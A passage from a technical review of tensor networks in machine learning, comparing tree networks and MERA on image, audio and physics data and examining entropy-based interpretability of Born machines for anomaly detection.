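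Valverde and colleagues give this result as 89.9%. That appears to be a mistake, because Stoudenmire quotes that figure for AlexNet, a neural network used as a comparison. The tables in *Supervised Learning with Projected Entangled Pair States* (2020) and *Machine learning with tree tensor networks, CP rank constraints, and tensor dropout* (Chen and Barthel, 2023) both list the tree-and-chain model at 89.0% and AlexNet at 89.9%.

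### The same layers on other data

Wall and D'Aguanno built their trees in the same way, without labels, and then fitted only the weights at the top. On the easy task of telling zeros from ones in MNIST, with images shrunk to 16 × 16, a tree with bond dimensions of at most 79 reached a test F1 score of 0.9985. The F1 score combines the rates of false alarms and missed cases, and 1 is perfect. The tree can also classify an image with missing pixels by summing over the unknown features. Its score was almost as high when it used only about half of the rows or columns.

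Wall and D'Aguanno's second data set came from smartphones that people carried while walking, sitting, standing or lying down. Each example had 128 measurements of acceleration and 128 of rotation, and the task was to tell walking from not walking. They interleaved the two series, so that the first layer merged the acceleration and rotation at one moment and higher layers merged longer and longer stretches of time. The tree scored 0.9627 on the test set, with bond dimensions of up to 812. So the method also works on time series, but this tree compressed its 256 inputs much less than the tree for zeros and ones did.

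### Training every tensor

Labels can also guide the training of the whole tree. In *Machine Learning by Unitary Tensor Network of Hierarchical Tree Structure* (2017), Liu, Ran and colleagues trained trees in which every tensor is an isometry that merges a 2 × 2 patch. They borrowed the training method from MERA, which updates one tensor, T, at a time. The method holds the other tensors fixed and contracts them with the training images and labels into a single "environment" tensor E. The objective is then the overlap between T and E. An SVD of E gives the isometry that maximizes this overlap, so there is no step size to choose. To derive this objective from the usual squared error, Liu and colleagues had to treat the length of the output as constant, which is only approximately true.

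They trained one yes-or-no tree for each digit, with bond dimensions from 8 to 10, on 16 × 16 pixel images. Choosing the digit whose tree responded most strongly gave 95% test accuracy. With 1,000 training images per class, test accuracy fell once the bond dimension exceeded 4, while training accuracy kept rising. They also trained a tree to tell horses from planes in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, which they converted to grey. *Survey on Computational Applications of Tensor Network Simulations* (2024) reports their accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 75% but doesn't mention that the task had only two classes, so guessing would give 50%.

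Chen and Barthel trained all the tensors at once by gradient descent, again with 2 × 2 patches and 16 × 16 images. Their unrestricted trees overfit severely, reaching only 92–93% on held-out MNIST images. On Fashion-MNIST, they reached nearly 100% on the training set but about 84% on held-out images. Stoudenmire's tree also had unrestricted tensors, but it used labels only at the top and scored 98.08% on MNIST. This agrees with Stoudenmire's suggestion that building the lower layers from the data alone may help a model generalise. However, the two trees also differed in shape, image size and starting point, so the comparison isn't clean.

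Chen and Barthel restricted each tensor to a sum of r simple terms. Each term takes a weighted sum of the entries in each of the four incoming vectors and multiplies the four sums together. With a bond dimension of 16 and r = 64, this cuts a tensor from about a million numbers to 5,120. Test accuracy rose to 98.3% on MNIST and 88.5% on Fashion-MNIST. Tensor dropout, which randomly leaves out some of the terms during training, raised Fashion-MNIST accuracy to 90.3%.

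A tree can also model the images themselves instead of their labels. In *Tree Tensor Networks for Generative Modeling*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) replaced the chain in Han and colleagues' Born machine with a tree. Trees have the same kind of canonical form as chains, so the sweeping training and exact sampling still work.

On black-and-white MNIST digits, the average negative log-likelihood of the test images (lower is better) was 101.45 for the chain, 96.88 for a tree with the pixels in row order, and 94.25 for a tree that merged pixels close together in two dimensions. The best tree therefore gave a typical test image about 1,300 times the probability that the chain did. More than a third of the 7.2-point improvement came from changing the order of the pixels. Cheng and colleagues also tested a tree-shaped model from classical statistics, with a two-valued hidden variable at each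 branching point, which did much worse, at 175.8.

### Neighbours on different branches

Stoudenmire mentions that trees have "certain known deficiencies as a coarse-graining scheme". The main one is that a tree can combine information about two pixels only at the tensor where their branches meet. In a binary tree over eight pixels in a line, pixels 3 and 4 meet in the first layer, but pixels 4 and 5, which are just as close, meet only at the top.

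The matching pixels from before illustrate this drawback. Suppose eight pixels form four matching pairs, each black or white independently of the others. If the pairs are (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) and (7, 8), every tensor in the first layer can reduce four directions to two without loss, and the block of pixels 1 to 4 needs four directions. If the pairs shift by one pixel to (2, 3), (4, 5), (6, 7) and (8, 1), pixels 1 and 2 take all four combinations equally often, and with the cosine and sine map the first layer cannot drop any directions. The block of pixels 1 to 4 then needs eight directions, because pixels 1 and 4 have their partners in the other half. The tree has to carry the value of pixel 4 to the top, although merging it with pixel 5 at the bottom would have removed the repetition.

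A longer boundary between regions generally requires a larger bond dimension. Two halves of a 16 × 16 image meet along a line of 16 pixel pairs. If the two pixels in each pair matched but were otherwise random, a tree would need a bond dimension of 2^16 = 65,536 to carry the matches. Real images are much more regular, but the dependence across the boundary still takes up part of the dimension of every bond on the way to the top.

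Most adjacent pixels are merged early. In a tree that merges 2 × 2 patches of a 16 × 16 image, 256 of the 480 adjacent pairs are merged in the first layer, and only 32 at the top. But those 32 pairs lie along the two lines through the middle of the image, where a centred digit has many of its strokes. Reading the pixels row by row, as Stoudenmire did with MNIST, also delays the merging of vertical neighbours until at least the fifth layer.

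Chen and Barthel offer some evidence that these distances matter. On Fashion-MNIST, trees that merged two inputs at a time scored about 4 percentage points lower than trees that merged four. They attribute the gap to the longer paths in the two-input trees, where information from the left and right halves of an image passes through seven layers before it meets, compared with three in the four-input trees. However, the number and size of the tensors also differed, and the two-input trees needed an extra penalty to stop some tensor entries from diverging, so path length may not explain the whole gap.

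Wall and D'Aguanno's tree for zeros and ones joins the upper and lower halves of the image only at its top. They calculated how strongly the trained weights for each class linked a central pixel to every other pixel, and the links were stronger on that pixel's side of the boundary between the halves. The tree's structure did not force this result, because the links were about equally strong in both halves when they required the weights for the two classes to be perpendicular and of length one. With that requirement, the test score fell from 0.9985 to 0.979.

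A better grouping of pixels can move the boundaries between groups, but any tree over an image separates some neighbouring pixels. MERA addresses this with disentanglers, which act across the boundaries before each merger.

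## What does MERA add to a tree, and has it helped on data?

Guifré Vidal proposed MERA for quantum systems in 2007 and 2008. Its disentanglers remove as much short-range dependence between neighbouring branches as possible, so the bonds above do not need to encode it.

### How one layer works

On a line of sites, each layer has two steps:

1. Disentangle. A tensor U acts on each pair of neighbours that the coming merger would separate: sites 2 and 3, 4 and 5, 6 and 7. It takes in two indices and gives out two of the same size. U is unitary, meaning that UᵀU and UUᵀ both equal the identity, so it rotates the joint space of the two sites and loses nothing.
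2. Merge. One isometry combines sites 1 and 2, another combines 3 and 4, and so on. Each drops some directions, as in a tree.

The next layer does the same to half as many sites.

The eight pixels in shifted matching pairs, (2, 3), (4, 5), (6, 7) and (8, 1), illustrate the benefit. MERA can place a disentangler on each matching pair, including the pair that joins the two ends. Each disentangler flips the second pixel if the first is white and leaves it alone if the first is black. This rule only permutes the four possible configurations, so it is unitary. Since the two pixels always match, the second always comes out black. Each isometry then merges a site that varies with one that is always black, so it can reduce four directions to two without loss. Pixels 1 to 4 now need four directions instead of the eight that a tree needed.

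The disentangler moves the dependence to where the isometry can compress it, but does no compression itself. *Quantum Machine Learning for Chemistry and Physics* (2021) points out that replacing every disentangler with the identity gives back a tree. A MERA can therefore represent anything that a tree with the same bond dimension can. Experiments are needed to tell whether training finds something better than a tree, and whether the extra parameters would have helped more elsewhere.

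### Loops that mostly cancel

In MERA, the disentangler on pixels 4 and 5 sends one output to the left branch and one to the right. These branches meet higher up and close a loop, so MERA is not a tree. Unitarity limits the computation needed to contract the network.

Suppose a MERA is used as a Born machine to compute the joint probabilities of three neighbouring pixels. The calculation joins two copies of the network at all the remaining pixels. Where both of a disentangler's pixels are joined, it and its counterpart in the second copy multiply to the identity and drop out. The isometries above them then cancel in the same way. This leaves only the tensors on paths leading up through the network from the three pixels, a set physicists call the causal cone.

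The cone stays narrow because three neighbouring sites always touch two disentanglers, which act on four sites. Those four sites enter three isometries, so the cone also has three sites at the next level, and the same count repeats at each level above. With 1,024 pixels, the calculation passes through about ten layers and uses only a few tensors in each.

The tensors in the cone can still require a lot of computation. According to Orús, the work needed to optimise a standard binary MERA grows as χ⁹, compared with typically χ⁴ for a tree and χ³ for a chain. Doubling the bond dimension χ therefore multiplies the work by 512 for a MERA, 16 for a tree and 8 for a chain, so MERA calculations usually have to use smaller bond dimensions.

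### Entropy that grows with the logarithm of length

The number of bonds one must cut to separate a block of L neighbouring sites from the rest limits how much dependence a network can hold between them. Each bond adds at most ln χ to the entropy. A chain has two such bonds, one at each end of the block, so the entropy is at most 2 ln χ however long the block is. In a MERA, the cut crosses a few bonds at each end of the block at every scale until the block has shrunk to a few sites, which takes about log₂ L rounds, so the limit grows as log L. The entropy of quantum chains at a phase transition grows the same way, which is why physicists wanted such a network.

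In a tree, a block that coincides with a whole branch connects to the rest of the network through a single bond, which limits the block's entropy to ln χ. Orús lists the entropy of a tree as constant on average, like that of a chain.

Logarithmic growth is slow, though, so a chain can match it over moderate lengths by using larger bonds. If the entropy of a block were exactly ln L, a chain would need a bond dimension of at least √L, which is only 28 for 784 sites and 1,000 for a million. MERA's advantage in one dimension is therefore largest for very long inputs, provided that their dependence grows with length.

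A variant called branching MERA splits into several copies at each scale, and its entropy can grow in proportion to L. In 2024, Hou and colleagues built a hybrid quantum-classical classifier on this design. Valverde and colleagues cite it for its greater capacity, but greater capacity does not show that the disentanglers improved predictions.

### Why classification is harder

The cancellation needs two copies of the network, but a classifier contracts only one copy with the feature vectors of an image. No disentangler is paired with its mirror image, so all the loops remain. As *Number-State Preserving Tensor Networks as Classifiers for Supervised Learning* explains, the computation needed for exact contraction then typically grows too fast with the number of inputs for a general MERA to be practical.

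*Hierarchical quantum classifiers* (Grant, Benedetti et al., 2018) estimates how many multiplications it takes to simulate tree and MERA classifiers. For an N × N image, a two-dimensional MERA takes about χ^(11N−16). With N = 28 and χ = 2, that is 2^292, or roughly 10^88, while the formula for a two-dimensional tree gives about 25,000. A one-dimensional MERA is feasible but still demanding, at about N⁶ for χ = 2.

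The feature vectors of a single image form a product, so the image has no entanglement to remove. A disentangler acting on grey pixels usually creates entanglement. It can reduce the dependence shared across a data set while making each example harder to represent.

In *Deep learning and the renormalization group*, Bény (2013) proposed using MERA to model the data, with ordinary probabilities replacing its quantum parts. Each disentangler and isometry becomes a table of conditional probabilities, and together they form a hierarchical Bayesian network that generates an image from the coarsest scale down to the pixels. Each layer can add dependence at only one scale. The bonds are random variables with their own probabilities, which makes them easier to interpret than bonds with negative entries.

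This conversion preserves the narrow cone, so one can compute the probabilities of a small group of neighbouring pixels without sampling, but the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the group. Bény therefore proposed training the first layer on short-range patterns, coarse-graining the training data through it, and then training the next layer on the result. This takes little computation if short-range patterns determine the whole distribution, an assumption that physicists often make but that Bény did not expect to hold for images. If the assumption fails, coarse-graining the data may require sampling. Bény reported no experiments.

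### Disentanglers as wavelets

Another approach is to choose the disentanglers by hand. A wavelet transform splits a signal into a smoothed version of half the length and the detail lost in smoothing, then repeats this on the smoothed version. In 2016, Evenbly and White showed that some wavelet transforms correspond to MERA networks. In *A Multi-Scale Tensor Network Architecture for Classification and Regression* (2020), Reyes and Stoudenmire used this correspondence to build fixed MERA layers for data.

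The simplest wavelet, Haar, replaces each pair of neighbours by their sum divided by √2. Daubechies-4 replaces four neighbours by the weighted sum

y = D₁x₁ + D₂x₂ + D₃x₃ + D₄x₄,

with weights of about 0.483, 0.837, 0.224 and −0.129. It then moves along by two places, so each input contributes to two outputs.

Two angles are enough to produce these weights. With the feature map (1, x), expand the product of the feature vectors and keep only terms that contain a single x. On these terms, the disentangler rotates a pair of inputs by an angle θ_U. For the four inputs of one output, the two values that reach the isometry are

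x₂′ = sin θ_U x₁ + cos θ_U x₂, from the pair (x₁, x₂),

x₃′ = cos θ_U x₃ − sin θ_U x₄, from the pair (x₃, x₄).

The isometry keeps one combination of them, set by a second angle:

y = cos θ_V x₂′ + sin θ_V x₃′.

Substituting the first two lines into the third, with θ_U = π/6 (30°) and θ_V = π/12 (15°), gives

- D₁ = sin θ_U cos θ_V = 0.500 × 0.966 = 0.483
- D₂ = cos θ_U cos θ_V = 0.866 × 0.966 = 0.837
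- D₃ = cos θ_U sin θ_V = 0.866 × 0.259 = 0.224
- D₄ = −sin θ_U sin θ_V = −0.500 × 0.259 = −0.129

Reyes and Stoudenmire print the formulas for D₁ and D₄ with the opposite signs. At their stated angle of π/6, these formulas give −0.483 and +0.129, so anyone using them as printed has to set θ_U = −π/6. The matrices they print for the two tensors are consistent with +π/6, so the error seems to be only in the formulas.

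Setting θ_U to zero shows what the disentangler contributes. The weights on x₁ and x₄ vanish, and with θ_V = 45° the layer becomes the Haar average of x₂ and x₃, which a tree can compute. The disentangler lets neighbouring outputs overlap. This changes what the layer throws away. To first order, the Haar layer drops the difference between two neighbours, so it loses something whenever the signal rises or falls. The Daubechies layer drops

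0.129x₁ + 0.224x₂ − 0.837x₃ + 0.483x₄,

which is zero whenever the four values lie on a straight line.

The match with wavelets is exact only to first order in the inputs. The isometry discards any term in which both of its incoming sites contribute a factor of x, so some products of nearby inputs disappear or change. Reyes and Stoudenmire accept these errors because the choice of wavelet was somewhat arbitrary. But products of inputs distinguish a tensor network from a linear model, so the errors could matter for tasks that depend on those products.

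### Training coarse, then fine

Reyes and Stoudenmire put a matrix product state on top of the wavelet layers and trained only the matrix product state, using the usual two-site sweeps. To pass an example through a layer, they applied the layer's tensors one at a time and used truncated SVDs to keep the result as a chain, an approximation they describe as very accurate.

Since everything after the feature map is linear, one can also move trained weights down to a finer scale. If a layer M turns Φ(x) into MΦ(x), then

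W · (MΦ(x)) = (MᵀW) · Φ(x).

Transposed isometries split each site of the trained chain into two, transposed disentanglers act across the boundaries between neighboring pairs, and SVDs restore the chain structure. The new model has twice as many tensors to train but gives essentially the same outputs, and an ordinary neural network has no comparable exact step.

The first test was to tell recordings made on a bus from recordings made on a beach, with 234 ten-second clips of each for training. Each clip has 441,000 samples, which Reyes and Stoudenmire padded with zeros to 2^19 = 524,288. Before the MERA, they applied repeated Haar averages to the raw waveform. For example, 12 averages left 128 values per clip, and 14 left 32. Even 128 values amount to only about 11 per second, whereas audible sound starts at around 20 vibrations per second, so most of what a listener would use to recognise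 a bus was lost before the data reached the first disentangler.

The second test used daily mean temperatures of the Fisher River from 1988 to 1991. The task was to predict the next day's temperature from a block of consecutive days in the last two years of that period.

In both tests, performance generally got worse with more wavelet layers. On the audio clips, the gap between training and test accuracy was smaller with 14 Haar averages than with 12. Reyes and Stoudenmire interpret this as a sign that coarse-graining improves generalisation, but a tree could compute those averages too, so the result doesn't show whether disentanglers help.

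Training at a coarse scale and then projecting to the next finer scale gave better results than starting from random tensors at the finer scale, with the same number of sweeps there. But the projected model had received more training in total because of its sweeps at the coarse scale. The projection also works for any linear coarse-graining, including a tree. Reyes and Stoudenmire did not isolate the effect of the disentanglers by running the same model with θ_U = 0.

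### Switching on the disentanglers in a trained tree

*Number-State Preserving Tensor Networks as Classifiers for Supervised Learning*, by Evenbly, is the most direct test. To avoid the heavy computation of a general MERA, Evenbly allowed only tensors that work as lookup tables, with one definite output for every combination of definite inputs. A string then passes through the network as a set of definite values, and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of tensors. Training changes one table at a time, choosing for each combination of inputs the output that would classify the most training strings correctly.

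The task was to read 24 numbers, each −1, 0 or 1, and decide whether their sum was positive, zero or negative. Evenbly trained a binary tree with bond dimension 9 for 20 sweeps, then switched on the disentanglers and continued for 40 more. Averaged over the best 90 of 100 runs, the test error fell from 14.91% for the tree to 1.86% for the MERA, compared with 67% for guessing.

This is a large improvement, and here it did come from adding disentanglers to a working tree. But the tree was probably limited by its bond dimension of 9. Four of these numbers have nine possible sums, from −4 to 4, which fit on a bond of that size, but eight numbers have 17 possible sums, which do not. A tree with bond dimension 17 could carry every sum and solve the task exactly. The result therefore shows that disentanglers helped at a fixed bond dimension, but not whether they would beat a wider tree.

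Evenbly's disentanglers were also lookup tables that did not have to be reversible, so they could send several input pairs to the same output pair. For example, a table could turn (1, −1) into (0, 0), which leaves the total unchanged and makes extreme sums rarer. Vidal's unitary disentanglers cannot merge configurations like this, so some of the gain may have come from extra compression.

### Trees against MERA circuits

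Grant and colleagues compared the two designs as quantum circuits, which they mostly simulated on ordinary computers. Each circuit had eight inputs. The tree used seven two-site gates, and the MERA added four disentanglers. These are disentanglers in Vidal's sense because the gates in a quantum circuit are unitary.

The data were MNIST digits reduced to their eight leading principal components. With general complex gates, the mean test accuracies over five runs were:

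| Task | Tree | MERA |
|---|---|---|
| Greater than 4, or not | 77.56% | 79.10% |
| Even or odd | 83.53% | 84.85% |
| 0 or 1 | 99.77% | 99.74% |
| 2 or 7 | 97.63% | 98.86% |

The tree was slightly more accurate than MERA at telling 0 from 1, and at telling even digits from odd when the gates were real, although Grant and colleagues write that MERA was more accurate in all cases. MERA's largest gain over the tree was 1.5 percentage points, with a circuit that had four more gates. They did not compare MERA with a tree that had the same number of parameters.

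The inputs were also an odd test of disentanglers. Principal components are uncorrelated by construction, and neighbouring components don't correspond to neighbouring parts of an image. The disentanglers therefore had no short-range correlation to remove, only subtler dependence. Reducing the images this far also lowered accuracy by much more than either circuit design could recover. Plain logistic regression on the full images scored 87.09% on the first task.

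Quantum states are closer to what Vidal designed MERA for. *Multi-class quantum classifiers with tensor network circuits for quantum phase recognition* (2021) reports circuits that identify the phase of a chain of quantum spins from its lowest-energy state. With the same type of gate, the tree reached 94% accuracy and the MERA 95.6% under one way of reading the output, and 82% and 90% under another. The spreads were about 2 and 0.7 points in the first comparison and 4 and 7 in the second, so MERA's advantage is not clear-cut even here.

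*Classical versus Quantum* (Araz and Spannowsky, 2022) trained circuits and ordinary tensor networks on simulated particle collisions. The task was to distinguish jets of particles produced by top quarks from background jets, using six pixels from the centre of a detector image. The score is the chance that a random top-quark image ranks above a random background image, so guessing would score 0.5. In the table, d is the length of each pixel's feature vector.

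| d | χ | Chain: parameters, score | Tree: parameters, score | MERA: parameters, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 230, 0.811 | 235, 0.755 | 1,225, 0.850 |
| 2 | 10 | 860, 0.819 | 1,320, 0.803 | 13,400, 0.840 |
| 2 | 20 | 3,320, 0.818 | 9,040, 0.849 | 181,600, 0.848 |
| 5 | 10 | 2,150, 0.894 | 1,950, 0.873 | 18,200, 0.901 |

MERA did better in one comparison even after allowing for size. With d = 2, the smallest MERA scored 0.850 with 1,225 parameters, and the tree needed 9,040 to match it. But larger bonds did not improve the MERA, and a longer feature vector helped all three networks more. The chain with d = 5 beat every MERA with d = 2 and had 2,150 parameters. A tree with d = 10 and χ = 20 scored 0.896 with 14,800 parameters, close to the best MERA. The scores have no error bars, so small differences mean little.

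The parameter counts also imply that the extra tensors in the first layer widened each index from d to χ, which a unitary tensor cannot do. So although these networks had the layout of a MERA, part of their gain may have come from richer features instead of disentangling. In the circuits, where the gates were unitary, the tree scored 0.893 with 9 trainable angles and the MERA scored 0.914 with 17.

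The number of parameters rose quickly with more pixels. On 4 × 4 images with d = 10 and χ = 20, the tree had 64,800 parameters and the MERA had over 10 million. Araz and Spannowsky also found that larger bonds flattened the loss landscape, so most changes to the parameters barely altered the loss and gradient descent became harder.

### MERA layers without a tree to compare

Hallam, Grant and colleagues (2017), in *Compact Neural Networks Based on the Multiscale Entanglement Renormalization Ansatz*, used MERA to shrink part of an ordinary image classifier. The classifier had convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, followed by two large weight matrices. They replaced these matrices with MERA-shaped factorisations and trained them from scratch with the rest of the network.

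On CIFAR-10, the original network scored 88.9% with about 17 million parameters in its fully connected layers. The MERA version scored 88.5% with 1,192, and a tensor-train version scored 87.9% with 1,312. On CIFAR-100, the original scored 61.8%, MERA 58.4% and the tensor train 57.9%. MERA's lead over the tensor train is convincing only on CIFAR-10, because the spread across ten runs for the two compressed networks was 0.1 to 0.2 points there and 0.6 points on CIFAR-100.

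In Hallam and colleagues' experiments, MERA's main benefit was compression. Shrinking the fully connected layers by a factor of 14,000 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.4 points, which suggests that the convolutional layers accounted for most of the accuracy. MERA's lead over the tensor train might come from its disentanglers or just from its layered layout. Hallam and colleagues expected a tree to do worse because it puts some neighbouring inputs on different branches, but they did not test one.

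Their design also doesn't coarse-grain the image. It arranges the 4,096 outputs of the convolutional layers in a tensor with 12 two-valued indices, whose order has no obvious connection with scale in the picture. Each merging tensor passes one index upwards and another straight to the output, so the layer does not reduce its input to a few coarse features.

Kong, Liu and Henao (2021), in *Quantum Tensor Network in Machine Learning*, trained a two-dimensional MERA directly on images by gradient descent to detect very small objects. They argued that the entropy a classifier needs grows with the length of the boundary around the object, and that a two-dimensional MERA can supply that much entropy.

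One task was to find a digit 3 among other digits scattered on a black background. On 64 × 64 images, the MERA scored higher than a convolutional network (78.4% against 76.0%). It scored lower on 128 × 128 images, where the object was relatively smaller (71.4% against 73.9%). It also scored lower on lung scans (76.0% against 78.0%) and on ordinary MNIST (90.3% against 98.3%). Stoudenmire's tree had reached 98.08% on MNIST without disentanglers.

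MERA beat the convolutional network in only one of this work's four tests, so the results do not support Valverde and colleagues, who cite the work in calling MERA "an exceptional feature extractor". Kong and colleagues found that training depended heavily on the learning rate and the size of the initial tensors, and acknowledged that gradient descent may not suit MERA well. The low scores may therefore reflect poor training as much as the architecture.

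## What can be measured inside a trained tensor network?

Tensor networks allow exact calculations, which researchers have used to obtain probabilities and entropies from models of cyberattacks, particle collisions, film reviews and brain scans. The arithmetic is rarely in doubt, but some published interpretations of the results are questionable.

### From tensors to probabilities

Take a Born machine trained on black-and-white images, and suppose someone wants to know how often pixel 300 is white according to the model. The first step is to move the orthogonality centre to that pixel. In the ladder made of two copies of the chain, all the other tensors then cancel, which leaves only the central tensor C. It has a left bond a, a pixel value s and a right bond b, and it gives a small matrix:

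ρ(s, s′) = the sum over a and b of C(a, s, b) C(a, s′, b).

The two diagonal entries of a pixel's reduced density matrix are the exact probabilities that the pixel is black or white. With a bond dimension of 20, each entry is a sum of only 400 products.

Conditional probabilities require an extra matrix at the site of the known feature, as Aizpurua, Palmer and Orús (2024) describe in *Tensor Networks for Explainable Machine Learning in Cybersecurity*. The matrix lets only the known value through, and the result is then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The tensors between this site and the site of the feature whose probability is being computed no longer cancel, so the calculation has to include them. The work grows in proportion to the length of that stretch of the chain and roughly as χ³.

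The same contraction gives the reduced density matrix of any group of features, but the matrix has d^k rows for k features. The matrix for two black-and-white pixels has four rows, and the matrix for 20 has more than a million. Exact calculation is therefore practical for small groups.

The entropy S(A) of a feature or group A is the entanglement entropy across a cut that separates A from everything else. The squared singular values across that cut are the eigenvalues of A's reduced density matrix, so this small matrix is enough to compute the entropy. The quantum mutual information of two features is

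I(A; B) = S(A) + S(B) − S(AB).

Hohenfeld, Beuerle and Mounzer (2025) extended these calculations to trees and real-valued features in *Explaining Anomalies with Tensor Networks*. Removing a real-valued feature from a probability means integrating over all its values. They used a feature map made of Legendre polynomials, scaled so that the square of each entry integrates to 1 and the product of any two different entries integrates to 0. Joining the two copies of the network at that feature then does the integration, and the tensors still cancel. The cosine and sine map lacks this property, because the product of its two entries integrates to 1/π. With that map, the same cancellation averages over pure black and pure white instead of all the greys.

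### Two bits with the same probabilities and different entropies

The entropies depend on the amplitudes Ψ, whereas the probabilities depend only on their squares. The table illustrates this difference for two bits and lists the amplitudes for the outcomes 00, 01, 10 and 11, in that order.

| Amplitudes | Probabilities | Classical mutual information | Entropy of one bit | Quantum mutual information |
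|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1, −1)/2 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 0 | ln 2 | 2 ln 2 |
| (1, 0, 0, 1)/√2 | ½, 0, 0, ½ | ln 2 | ln 2 | 2 ln 2 |

In the second row, the bits are independent fair coins. But the matrix of amplitudes, ½[1 1; 1 −1], has two equal singular values, so the entropy is ln 2, the maximum. In the third row, the bits always match, yet the entropy and quantum mutual information are the same as in the second.

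The first two rows give every outcome the same probability, so the log-likelihood used in training is the same for both. Which one a model learns depends on its starting point and the training procedure. A high entropy may therefore reflect dependence in the data or just a pattern of minus signs.

Low readings are more reliable than high ones. Under the model, the classical mutual information between a discrete feature and all the others together cannot exceed that feature's entropy, and the classical mutual information between two features cannot exceed their quantum mutual information. If either upper limit is close to zero, the features are nearly independent under the model.

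These readings can be defended as descriptions of the model, which includes the minus sign. This is a good defence when inputs can take values between black and white. If both pixels are mid-grey, the cosine and sine map turns each into (0.71, 0.71). Contracting these vectors with the first set of amplitudes and squaring gives 1, while the second set gives ¼. The two models agree on every black-and-white image but disagree on grey ones, and the entropy reflects that disagreement.

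Ran and Su make a broader case for transparency. They contrast "post hoc" explanations of deep networks, which may depend heavily on the data or the details of the model, with the intrinsic interpretability of probabilistic models such as Bayesian networks. A Born machine is also intrinsically interpretable because its marginal and conditional probabilities follow directly from its definition. They also argue that the nonlinear feature map does not harm interpretability in principle, since everything after it is linear. Their argument supports using exact probabilities as explanations more than it supports using entropies, which have no counterpart in a Bayesian network. Ran and Su acknowledge that a systematic framework for interpretability based on quantum physics would take much more work.

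### Explaining why an event is unusual

Aizpurua and colleagues trained a Born machine to detect cyberattacks. The security company CounterCraft supplied records of 674,704 computer events from five days, of which 1,007 belonged to reported incidents. Each event had 23 features, such as the user running a process and the path of the program that started it. They trained the model on the first 70% of the harmless events and flagged any later event to which it gave a low probability. On average, the model flagged 83.5% of the incident events and 1.39% of the harmless ones, and it caught every type of attack.

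The reported precision of 92.3% doesn't fit these counts if precision has its usual meaning, the share of alarms that are real. The remaining 30% of harmless events number about 202,000, so a rate of 1.39% means about 2,800 false alarms. Even if the model had flagged all 1,007 incident events, only about a quarter of its alarms would have been real.

The conditional probabilities are the clearest of these measurements. When feature 21 is known to be 0, the model's probability for the most common value of feature 1 rises from 0.54 to 0.78, and its probability for another value falls from 0.099 to 0.009. An analyst can check these probabilities by counting events.

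To explain an individual alarm, Aizpurua and colleagues look up the probability of each feature value separately and write the probability of the event as their product. This is correct only if the features are independent. For the two bits that always match, the outcome 01 never occurs, but each of its values has probability ½, so the product is ¼ and nothing looks unusual. Attacks that consist of unusual combinations of ordinary values would look harmless for the same reason.

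The chain can give an exact explanation instead, because the probability of an event is the product of each feature's probability given the features before it. For the outcome 01, the first bit is unremarkable, and the second is impossible given the first. But this explanation depends on the order of the features, and starting from the second bit makes the first bit the impossible one.

Aizpurua and colleagues also compared the model's probabilities for each feature with the actual frequencies. The gap tended to be larger for features with high entropy. They expected this, reasoning that a strongly entangled feature has a less independent distribution. However, if a model has learned the joint distribution correctly, its probabilities for a single feature match the frequencies no matter how strongly the features depend on one another. The gap therefore more likely means that the model fits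 those features worse, or that the two sets of events differ.

Entropy does not measure importance here either. Feature 2, the path of the parent process, had an average probability of 0.87 in harmless events and 0.03 in attacks, one of the largest contrasts in the data, but its entropy was below 0.2, among the lowest. A feature can be a good sign of an attack without depending on the other features. They also treat quantum mutual information as a rewriting of the classical formula, but the second row of the two-bit table contradicts this.

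Hohenfeld and colleagues tested chains and trees on heartbeats, satellite images and spam emails. In each data set, 5% of the training examples were unlabelled anomalies. Each score below is the chance that a model ranks a random anomaly as more unusual than a random normal example, measured on data held out from training.

| Model | Heartbeats | Satellite images | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
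| Tree | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Support vector machine | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Isolation forest | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Autoencoder | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

The tensor networks did about as well as the standard methods. They had 1.5 to 2.5 times as many parameters as the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and then reconstructs its input. They were also slow to train because the two-site updates have to run one after another.

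For the heartbeats, Hohenfeld and colleagues calculated the expected value and spread of each of the 140 measurements and marked where an abnormal beat fell outside that range. The largest departure was a sharp rise and reversal at the end, which is typical of a premature contraction. For one unusual email, they held the normal features fixed and calculated the values the model expected for the others. One of these expected values was itself outside the feature's usual range. The two methods give different information, and Hohenfeld and colleagues recommend using them together.

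They also compared quantum mutual information with the data, a check that the two-bit example shows is needed. Each satellite example had 36 features, a 3 × 3 patch of pixels in four colour bands. The chain and the tree gave similar patterns of mutual information between features, and a classical estimate from the normal examples showed the same pattern less sharply. The pattern did not appear when the classical estimate used the full training data, which included anomalies. This suggests that the models had learned the structure of the normal examples despite the anomalies, and that minus signs were not dominating the quantum mutual information. However, the comparison was made by eye and covered only one data set.

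Exact readings are less useful if a neural network has processed the data first. *Tensor Network for Anomaly Detection in the Latent Space* (Puljak, Pierini and Garcia-Saez, 2025) uses a chain to look for new physics in simulated proton collisions. An autoencoder first compressed each of the two particle jets in a collision from 300 numbers to as few as four, and the chain modelled the resulting eight. With a bond dimension of only 2, the chain scored 0.99 and 0.97 on two kinds of hypothetical particle and 0.69 on a third, where an earlier quantum method had scored 0.48. Puljak and colleagues report detection scores and running times but no entropies or mutual information. If they had computed the probability of each input, it would have described a coordinate that the autoencoder chose and that has no obvious physical meaning.

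### Choosing features by their entropy

A reading is more convincing if someone acts on it and the result turns out as predicted. Felser, Trenti and colleagues (2020), in *Quantum-inspired Machine Learning on high-energy physics data*, did this with a tree that classified about 700,000 simulated particle jets from the LHCb experiment at CERN by whether they came from a bottom quark or its antiparticle. The tree had 16 inputs: the charge, momentum and distance from the jet's axis of five types of particle, and the jet's total charge. It could abstain when unsure. It classified 54.5% of the test jets, 70.56% of them correctly, while a neural network classified 55.3%, 70.49% of them correctly.

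Felser and colleagues then ranked the inputs using two quantities computed from the trained tree. The first was the entropy of each input. They reasoned that an input with zero entropy can't affect the classification. The second was the correlation between each pair of inputs, since one of two perfectly correlated inputs is redundant. Unlike quantum mutual information, this correlation depends only on squared amplitudes, so the signs of the amplitudes don't affect it.

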